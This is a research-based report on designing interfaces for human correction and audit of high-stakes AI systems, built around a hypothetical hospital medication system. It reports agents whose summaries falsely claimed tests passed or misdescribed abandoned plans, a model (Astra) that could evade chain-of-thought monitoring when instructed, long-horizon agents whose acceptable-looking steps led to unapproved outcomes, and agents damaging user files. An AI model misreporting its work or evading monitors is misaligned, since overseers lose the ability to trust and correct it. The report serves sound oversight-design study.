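# Interfaces for human correction and audit of high-stakes AI systems

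## What human oversight of an AI system requires

Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor an AI system, and intervene in it, in order to reduce the risk of its use. An overseer is a person who has that job. Engineers and psychologists studied the same job for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and lawmakers have since written it into rules for AI, notably Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Organisations lean on it heavily. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools, beyond producing text or a score.)

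The need for human oversight is greatest for high-stakes AI systems, meaning those whose errors can cause serious or irreversible harm to people, property or rights. For example, a hypothetical hospital might use an AI system that reviews and changes 10,000 medication orders a day, lowering doses or swapping drugs, and makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000. That comes to ten harmful orders a day, or 3,650 a year. For comparison, dispensing errors such as the wrong drug or strength can occur at rates above 1%, according to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, though filling a prescription is a different task.

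This system is high-stakes because a wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill. Once a nurse has given the drug, correcting the record does nothing for the patient, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment it spots late. The software changes an order in well under a second, and the dose may follow within the hour, so a reviewer may have less than an hour to catch an error. A software fault can also harm more patients than a tired doctor's mistake, because it recurs with every patient who fits the pattern until somebody notices.

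### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms often used interchangeably, by timing and level. Control acts before or during operation and is part of how the system runs. In the hospital, a fixed limit that blocks any dose above it is a control, and so is a pharmacist who must release each order. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of management and policy, as in a monthly review of orders that went wrong. The two overlap when a person watches a running system and steps in when needed, because that oversight works by triggering a control. Manheim and Homewood hold that all preventive oversight depends on control in this way. For example, an alert about an unusual dose can prevent harm only if the person who reads it can hold the order.

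Manheim and Homewood use common shorthand for a person's position relative to the system. Someone "in the loop" has to act before the system can proceed, someone "on the loop" watches it run and may interrupt, and someone "after the loop" reviews what it did. None of these positions guarantees effective oversight. A person who only approves predetermined decisions gives an automated process just the appearance of oversight. Some systems, such as the low-level control of a car's fuel injection, run too fast for anyone to intervene. Others make changes whose effects people do not understand well enough to judge on the spot. Manheim and Homewood see AI-written changes to complex software this way, since developers can test the changes but achieve little by watching them happen.

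Whoever deploys the system therefore needs to make an argument for each risk that covers how quickly the failure would unfold, how bad it would be and whether anyone could detect it. Saying that there is a human in the loop is not enough. The hypothetical hospital can at least begin to make this argument, because some minutes usually pass between a change to an order and the patient swallowing the pill. If the same software adjusted infusion pumps directly, the pharmacist would see each change only after the pump had started delivering the new dose.

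### The task and the people around it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, gives a wider definition. It describes human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. This definition includes halting an order in real time, which Manheim and Homewood would call control. The difference is mostly in terminology, and the wider definition suits interface design because the same pharmacist monitors the system and halts orders from the same screen.

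Their architecture has two layers. The task layer consists of the medication orders, the AI system, the doctors and nurses who use it, and the ward's protocols and deadlines. The oversight layer surrounds it and has the same kinds of parts: an oversight task, the people who perform it, any software that helps them, and the organisation that gives them time and authority. One person can belong to both layers, such as a doctor who uses the system to prescribe and overrides a bad suggestion. Writing down these parts can expose gaps. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for a hiring system, they found that its two designated overseers could each assume the other was checking, so that neither took responsibility.

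The oversight layer usually needs to be split further into three kinds. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a pharmacist restores the original dose before the nurse gives it. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together. An engineer might see that a month's errors cluster in patients with poor kidney function, and then retrain the system or restrict its use. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a compliance officer uses patient reports to order a retraining. The hospital needs information to pass between all three. Ten errors a day, spread over several pharmacists and three shifts, look unrelated to the people who fix them, and the common cause shows up only if each fix is also reported to someone who tallies them.

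Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example with a newborn who has a rare metabolic disorder. That person must understand the situation well enough to take charge safely, and must receive a signal that the handover is needed, which a system that errs without any sign of trouble doesn't give. In error detection, the overseer has to find the bad output unprompted and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the overseer corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who catches many errors can still fail at synergy by changing sound orders.

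### What the overseer needs

A hospital can fill every box in this architecture and still leave patients unprotected, because the people in the boxes may lack what the job takes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an effective overseer:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
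- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and to know which action would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion can destroy and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander;
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due.

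An overseer must meet all four conditions, and together they suffice. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague how much is enough. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the person can disregard the ranking and report the problem.

Suppose a pharmacist on the night shift sees on the review screen that the AI system has multiplied a child's dose by ten. She knows the right dose, is wide awake and wants to fix the error, but her account is read-only. She meets three conditions but lacks causal power, which makes her what Sterz and colleagues call a mere observer. Adding a button may not help, because they also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A form for reporting concerns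 is a pseudo-option on a Friday night if nobody reads it until Monday. Power over the system's effects can be enough, however. If she can phone the ward and the nurse will hold the dose on her word, she has some causal power even though she cannot change anything in the software, though how much depends on whether anyone answers in time.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so the pharmacist with read-only access bears no responsibility for the overdose she could not stop. A hospital would be wrong to name her as the accountable overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm, the organisation has an illusion of control, and the overseer becomes the scapegoat.

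### Why good automation is hard to watch

Giving the pharmacist authority only requires changing her account. Knowledge and attention are harder to supply, and they tend to get harder to supply as the automation improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this case about process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate what they can, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch for failures and take over when they occur.

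Bainbridge argues that operators are poorly placed both to take over from an automated system and to monitor it. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may take over as a novice, when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need a mental picture of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. On monitoring, Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that operators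 cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the owners installed it to decide better or faster than an operator can. Operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task".

The half-hour limit should not be applied directly to medication orders, because it comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, and a pharmacist working through orders at least has something to read. The argument about skill transfers better. Bainbridge suspected that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. A pharmacist who trains after the AI system arrives is in the same position as those successors. Her remedies include regular hands-on practice, simulators, and automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds. If failure would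 be unacceptable and no reliable automatic response exists, she says, nobody should build the process. She also concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her term "ironies" to human factors engineering, the discipline that fits work and equipment to people. It argues that the discipline tends to treat human variability as a liability, although few of its common solutions would work without variability such as a pharmacist's decision to leave the checklist because something looks odd.

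Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in a setting similar to the invented hospital. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient. Some scenarios had no alerts, some had correct alerts, and some had faulty alerts that missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with faulty ones. They also left out the safe drug in 64.3%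 of scenarios with a false warning, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The experimenters had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Interruptions and more complicated cases made no significant difference.

The participants were students in a simulation, and every scenario contained a real error, so the percentages will not match those on a working ward. The results also don't count against using alerts in general. If the three miss rates stayed the same, alerts would have to fail in about 59% of scenarios before students missed more dangerous drugs with them than without. The bias still matters because, when alerts fail, it makes students miss more of these drugs than they would with no alerts.

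Experience only partly protects people from relying too much on an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In medication work, this bias can become routine. Some hospitals use machine learning to screen orders and suppress alerts that it rates as low-risk, and the editorial *When Silence Signals Safety* warns that staff may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the order is right. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system nearly always works, and the invented system is harmless 999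 times in 1,000.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Measuring a reviewer's performance requires three rates. The hit rate is the share of harmful orders that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound orders that the reviewer flags. The base rate is the share of all orders that are harmful, here 0.1%.

Suppose the reviewer reads all 10,000 orders, 10 of which are harmful, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. She flags 8 of the harmful orders and misses 2. She also flags about 500 of the 9,990 sound orders, so only about one in 63 of her flags is correct. Most of her flags are false because sound orders outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, not because her judgement is poor.

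She could simply become more suspicious, but that raises both rates together. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error, which is why a hit rate means little without a limit on false alarms. The paper's model makes the trade-off exact. Suppose each order gives the reviewer an overall impression of danger, scattered in a bell curve, and that harmful orders score higher on average by *d′* standard deviations. Then a false-alarm rate of α fixes the hit rate:

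$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\big(d' - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reviewer's 80% and 5% correspond to a *d′* of about 2.5. With that held constant, her options are these:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Harmful orders caught, of 10 | Sound orders flagged | Flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 5.6 | 100 | 1 in 19 |
| 5% | 80% | 8 | 500 | 1 in 63 |
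| 20% | 95% | 9.5 | 2,000 | 1 in 211 |

Real orders will not follow tidy bell curves, but catching more errors generally means raising more false alarms unless the reviewer has better evidence. In the model, total evidence is the sum of what is available anyway, what the reviewer's skill adds at each step of inspection, and what any automated checker adds. A 95% hit rate with 5% false alarms would take about 75% more evidence than she has now. If the automated checker breaks down, the hospital has to fall back on human skill, which Bainbridge expected to have deteriorated by then.

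False alarms take up a reviewer's time and can lead her to make harmful corrections. At an assumed five minutes each, 508 flags take 42 hours of work a day. If the reviewer undid all 500 sound changes and one reversal in fifty hurt a patient, she would cause ten harms while preventing eight. False alarms from software may also wear down the people who receive them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that studies have often found false alarms worse than misses for human performance and trust, although most of those studies used difficult detection tasks and one with easy errors found little difference.

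An overseer must also flag an error for the right reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as overseers, separately counts "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer names the rule that the error broke. A pharmacist who stops an order because of a supposed allergy, when the real problem is the dose, may well send it back with the dose unchanged.

The discussion so far assumed that the reviewer reads every order, which would take 83 hours a day at 30 seconds per order. Where no better measure of oversight exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If the hospital checks 20% of orders at random, the reviewer detects 80% of the harmful ones among them, and the ward corrects 90% of those in time, the product is 14.4%, or between one and two of the ten harmful orders. For the pharmacist with the read-only account, remediation is close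 to zero, so the product is also close to zero even if she detects every harmful order she checks.

### Seeing, approving, correcting, auditing

"Oversight" in a hospital's project plan can mean quite different kinds of work, which need different screens. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that lists several kinds of human involvement, such as approving an output, monitoring with the possibility of intervening, correcting a result or stopping the system, and examining an output after someone contests it. For interface design, these can be grouped into four tasks.

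Seeing means that the pharmacist can tell which orders the AI system changed, what each order was before and after the change, and what information the system used. This provides only epistemic access. For approving, the system holds the order and shows a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the system takes it. Correcting needs a correction interface, the controls with which a person stops, overrides, edits, undoes or retrains a system. These controls are the source of causal power. Auditing needs an audit trail, a protected record from which others can reconstruct what the system and its overseers did.

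One screen rarely does all four well. At two in the morning, the pharmacist needs to see the one dose that changed and have a way to hold it, while an investigator three months later needs the full record, including what was on her screen when she let the order through.

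## What the overseer sees

The pharmacist can judge a changed order only if her screen shows her the relevant facts in time to use them. Human-factors researchers call a person's grasp of such facts situation awareness. In 1995, the engineer Mica Endsley defined it as having three levels: perception (noticing the relevant facts), comprehension (understanding what they add up to), and projection (anticipating what will happen next).

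Suppose the AI system doubles a patient's daily dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from 3 mg to 6 mg. Each level needs something different from the display:

- Perception needs the patient's name, the old dose beside the new one, and a mark showing that the AI system made the change.
- Comprehension needs the latest clotting result with its date, the target range, and any other drug that alters warfarin's effect, such as an antibiotic the patient started yesterday.
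- Projection needs the time of the next dose, the likely effect on clotting over the next few days, and a warning if the system is about to make the same change for other patients.

A display can succeed at one level and fail at the next. If the clotting result is a week old and the screen leaves out the date, the pharmacist sees a normal number and draws the wrong conclusion.

### Alarms

Nobody can take in this much about 10,000 orders a day, so the hospital needs a way to direct the pharmacist's attention. Control rooms do this with alarms, which engineers try to reserve for events that need a timely response. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm management, puts the threshold at about ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Floods tend to come at the worst moment, because one failed pump can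 disturb the pressure, flow and temperature in everything downstream. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion.

Suppose an automated monitor checks the medication orders with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It sends the pharmacist about 508 alarms a day, or three or four every ten minutes. If half of them arrive during a four-hour morning round, she gets about eleven every ten minutes, which counts as an alarm flood.

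Plants rank alarms by how bad the consequence would be and how long the operator has to prevent it, so a tenfold overdose due in 20 minutes ranks above an equally bad one due tomorrow. High-priority alarms only stand out if they are rare, and a common guideline in the process industries is to keep them to about 5% of all alarms, which would be 25 a day here. Engineers also group alarms that share a cause, so forty flags from one faulty kidney rule become a single alarm listing forty patients. Some control rooms add a display organised around safety functions, which are the things a plant must keep doing to stay safe, whatever has failed.

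Ranking changes which orders the pharmacist reviews first, but it doesn't make the monitor better at telling harmful orders from sound ones. A harmful order that the monitor ranks too low will wait at the bottom of the list.

### Five views of an agent's work

The medication system might work as an agent, opening the patient's record, looking up laboratory results, rewriting the order and messaging the ward. Its overseer could follow the same work through quite different views:

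| View | What it reveals | What it hides | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw action log | Every recorded action, in order | The purpose of each action, and checks the agent never made | Very high |
| Step-by-step trace | Actions with the agent's stated reasons | Small errors among many plausible steps | High |
| Editable plan | Intended steps, before the agent acts | What the agent does afterwards | Low, but the agent has to wait |
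| Summary by another model | Main results and assumptions | Whatever the second model omits or misjudges | Low |
| Alert from an automated monitor | One suspected problem | Everything the monitor misses | Nothing until an alert, then the time to check it |

A major advantage of the raw log is that the software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, records each action as it happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents and found a median of 59 actions per session. At ten seconds per entry, reading a log of that length takes about ten minutes.

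A trace adds explanations and perhaps screenshots, which make each step clearer but give the overseer more to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because reading it took too much time and attention, and one said that following it closely made a person "more of a maintainer of AI".

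Plans are shorter and let the overseer correct a misunderstanding before it does any damage. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists a preview of the plan among the most practical means of oversight, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work. But in the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare plan and log, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. Departing from the plan didn't predict whether the developer later had to change the agent's code.

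Most developers rely on the agent's own summary of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are inevitable because a complete summary would be as long as the log, but the errors are more worrying. In one summary, the agent claimed that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run. The summaries also tended to describe the original plan in sessions where the agent had departed from it, which is when an overseer most needs to know what the agent did.

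A summary written by a second model instead of the agent may still mislead the overseer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the logs supported the agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. The model was judging claims rather than writing summaries, but a summarizer that accepted claims as readily would pass many of the agent's errors on to the overseer.

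An alert saves the most reading, provided that it also points to something the overseer can check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automated monitors can identify consequential choices that the agent did not bring to the user's attention and locate the supporting evidence. In the hospital, a useful alert would start with the changed dose and link to the log entry for the laboratory result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log verifies. If the agent reports that it checked kidney function but the log shows no such lookup, the pharmacist should see that first.

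### A survey of agent interfaces

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, looked at what designers already offer. They analysed 22 publicly available, interactive systems that carry out multi-step work and use tools or take actions. They grouped the interface elements into six design patterns:

- Visible thoughts, plans and actions let a user trace the agent's work, if the displayed reasoning is faithful and the level of detail is right.
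- Control transfer lets a user interrupt the agent or take over, though designers still have to decide what happens to an action already in progress.
- Watch mode requires the user to supervise directly while the agent is somewhere sensitive, such as a banking site. A user can sit in front of the screen without paying attention.
- Custom rules let a user say when the agent must ask for approval. The agent has to interpret vague rules correctly, and the system has to reject rules that would disable its safeguards.
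- Editable memory lets a user inspect and correct what the agent has stored about them, unless the developer buries the option in a menu.
- Sandbox displays show that the agent is working in an isolated environment, and ideally whether the isolation still holds. A poor measure of this could reassure users falsely.

The survey describes existing features but doesn't test whether they help people catch errors. Its most useful recommendation is that regulators start with features that developers have little commercial reason to build. Feng and colleagues note that many developers already display an agent's thoughts because users like it, but few report the health of the sandbox. A hospital equivalent might be a panel showing that the hard dose limits are switched on and when someone last tested them. A supplier might leave this panel out because pharmacists wouldn't miss it on an ordinary day.

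### Whether explanations help people find errors

Explaining an output can make people more willing to accept it without making them better at judging it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, gave people AI recommendations on classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Displays of uncertainty have done somewhat better. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI system's reliability on each case, but did not make their decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that, for decisions to improve, the person also has to know something the AI system doesn't. For example,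 learning that the system is unsure about a warfarin dose helps a pharmacist who can work out the right dose.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to summarise an agent's trace, again with 12 participants, who had to decide whether the agent's answer was right. One was a flowchart of the steps, another a short account with linked evidence, and the third a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly assessed 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked account and 65% with the list. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between designs, and the reasons participants gave are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows a reasonable process but leaves out the step that went wrong.

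They then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links into the trace, and compared it with the standard trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a negligible effect (Hedges' *g*, the difference in standard deviations, was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94). The reported figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants found errors faster, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271 (*g* = −0.65), although that interval also includes zero. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale (*g* = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

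Green ticks may have contributed to this misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand based on the agent's trace, so participants saw a tick beside any requirement that the trace wrongly showed as met. One participant said that a tick makes the system look 100% confident. The study was small, and participants could redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Still, an interface that makes people more confident in their mistakes without improving their hit rate is poorly suited to a hospital.

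People can also misread decisive evidence that is on their screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automated checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

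Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required, but in only 40 did they check a risk specific to the task. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. In Endsley's terms, the display supported perception in those five cases, but comprehension failed. Participants' confidence ratings were little help in identifying missed defects, since they were 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

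A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is suggestive at best. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may explain some of the gain, but it would cost a hospital little to show pharmacists which orders they approved later turned out to be wrong.

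### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI systems can display a chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works towards an answer. It looks like an account of why the model acted, but it may leave out the actual cause. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

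A chain of thought that isn't a faithful explanation can still be useful if it contains enough to expose misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability. The technical documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, defines it as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade monitoring when testers instructed it to.

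OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from these adversarial tests, that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor overall. But a model can misbehave less often and also leave fewer traces when it does, so a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning. Astra uses looped transformers, which run a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

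An overseer who finds incriminating text has good reason to stop the system, but finding none is a poor reason to approve an action. In the hospital, most harmful orders would probably be honest mistakes, which produce no incriminating text. If the AI system reads an old kidney result as a current one, the rest of its reasoning may be flawless. The pharmacist would do better with the result and its date, taken directly from the patient's record, than with three paragraphs on why the dose is appropriate.

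### Watching sequences of actions

A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a hospital blocks any single dose increase above 25%, and its AI system raises a patient's dose by 20% four times in two days. Every change passes the check, and the dose more than doubles.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that work for hours or days. During limited internal use of such a model, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured. The model kept trying when it met an obstacle, and its individual steps could look acceptable even when together they led to something no one would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the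 work and lets it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to review the actions taken in long sessions.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI was testing its own system, and its post gives neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt people less, which involves the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed actions.

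One established way to detect gradual change is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The monitor gives each step a suspicion score *x*, subtracts an allowance *k* for normal variation, and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

A monitor that keeps a running total adds the score for each change, minus a fixed allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If each 20% increase in a dose scores 0.20, the allowance is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.40, the total goes from 0.15 to 0.30 to 0.45. The alarm comes at the third increase, when the dose is 73% above where it started. *CURA* (2026) uses this kind of running total for agents that operate computers. It combines four types of signal about the agent's behaviour and sets the threshold to guarantee a limit on false alarms. Such a guarantee does not cover missed errors, and it generally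 holds only while the agent's work resembles the data that engineers used to set the threshold.

### The overseer's own job

Most research on oversight interfaces pays little attention to what it is like to respond to these displays for a whole shift. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with a total of 12 psychologists and computer scientists, all with grading experience. Participants first had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. In a second session, they designed paper prototypes of the interface they would have liked.

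Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI system's grade. They found this inefficient, and some reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One participant disliked looking for answers that the AI system had given too many points, because every correction hurt a student. Another looked for students whom the AI system might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience.

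The experts asked for a clearly defined role, insight into the AI system's abilities and decisions, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other people. Their prototypes included filters for unusual or borderline answers, confidence scores, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Some wanted a friendlier AI, in one case a dancing penguin, though Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like character may increase bias.

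They connect these wishes to research on work design, which links motivation to job features such as variety, autonomy, feedback and a tolerable workload. Tedium affects safety as well as comfort, because it weakens the self-control and fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. In the hospital, this could mean letting pharmacists choose which group of flagged orders to review first, and telling them when a correction prevented harm. The workshops didn't measure whether any of these designs helps people catch errors, and they included only 12 people, aged 20 to 32, which is a narrow basis for designing a night shift.

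Two of the four groups deliberately provided a single button to finish the whole task and none to accept or reject each answer. They thought a button beside every answer would draw the overseer back into grading everything. With only a finish button, every answer has to wait until the overseer is done, which is acceptable for exam grades but not for a dose due within the hour.

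## Asking a person to approve each action

A hospital might require its AI system to ask a person before every change, because a review at the end of the shift would come too late for a dose due within the hour. Approval covers one action at a time, while plan review happens earlier and covers many actions at once, such as a proposal to halve a drug's dose for every patient with failing kidneys. In supervision, the system acts without asking while a person watches and can interrupt.

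The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades an agent's autonomy by its user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. If the pharmacist is an approver and leaves her desk for ten minutes, sound orders wait along with harmful ones, which is dangerous when a sound order is for an urgent antibiotic. If she is an observer, all the orders go through while she is away, including the harmful ones.

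### The argument for permission prompts

Permission prompts are meant to prevent harm by requiring a person's consent to each action, on the assumption that people won't consent to harm. A prompt stops a harmful action only if the person reads it, understands what the action would do, recognizes that it is harmful, and refuses it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the person stops only 41% of harmful actions.

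People often approve actions without reading them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely to do this than the rest (61% versus 67%). The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven action types. These are self-reports from volunteers, but people have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

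Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. If a hospital responds to a near miss with a training video on the risks of AI, the video is unlikely to help much.

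High approval rates are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem. In the hospital, where 999 orders in 1,000 are sound, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

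Some people read the prompt and still can't tell what they're being asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is inside that file. In a hospital, a prompt might read "update order 48213, field 7, value 6" when the pharmacist needs to know that the system is about to double a patient's warfarin dose.

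To judge an action, a person may need information that isn't in the approval prompt, such as the patient's latest clotting result or earlier increases in the same dose. Errors can also be hard to see even when all the information is on the screen. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

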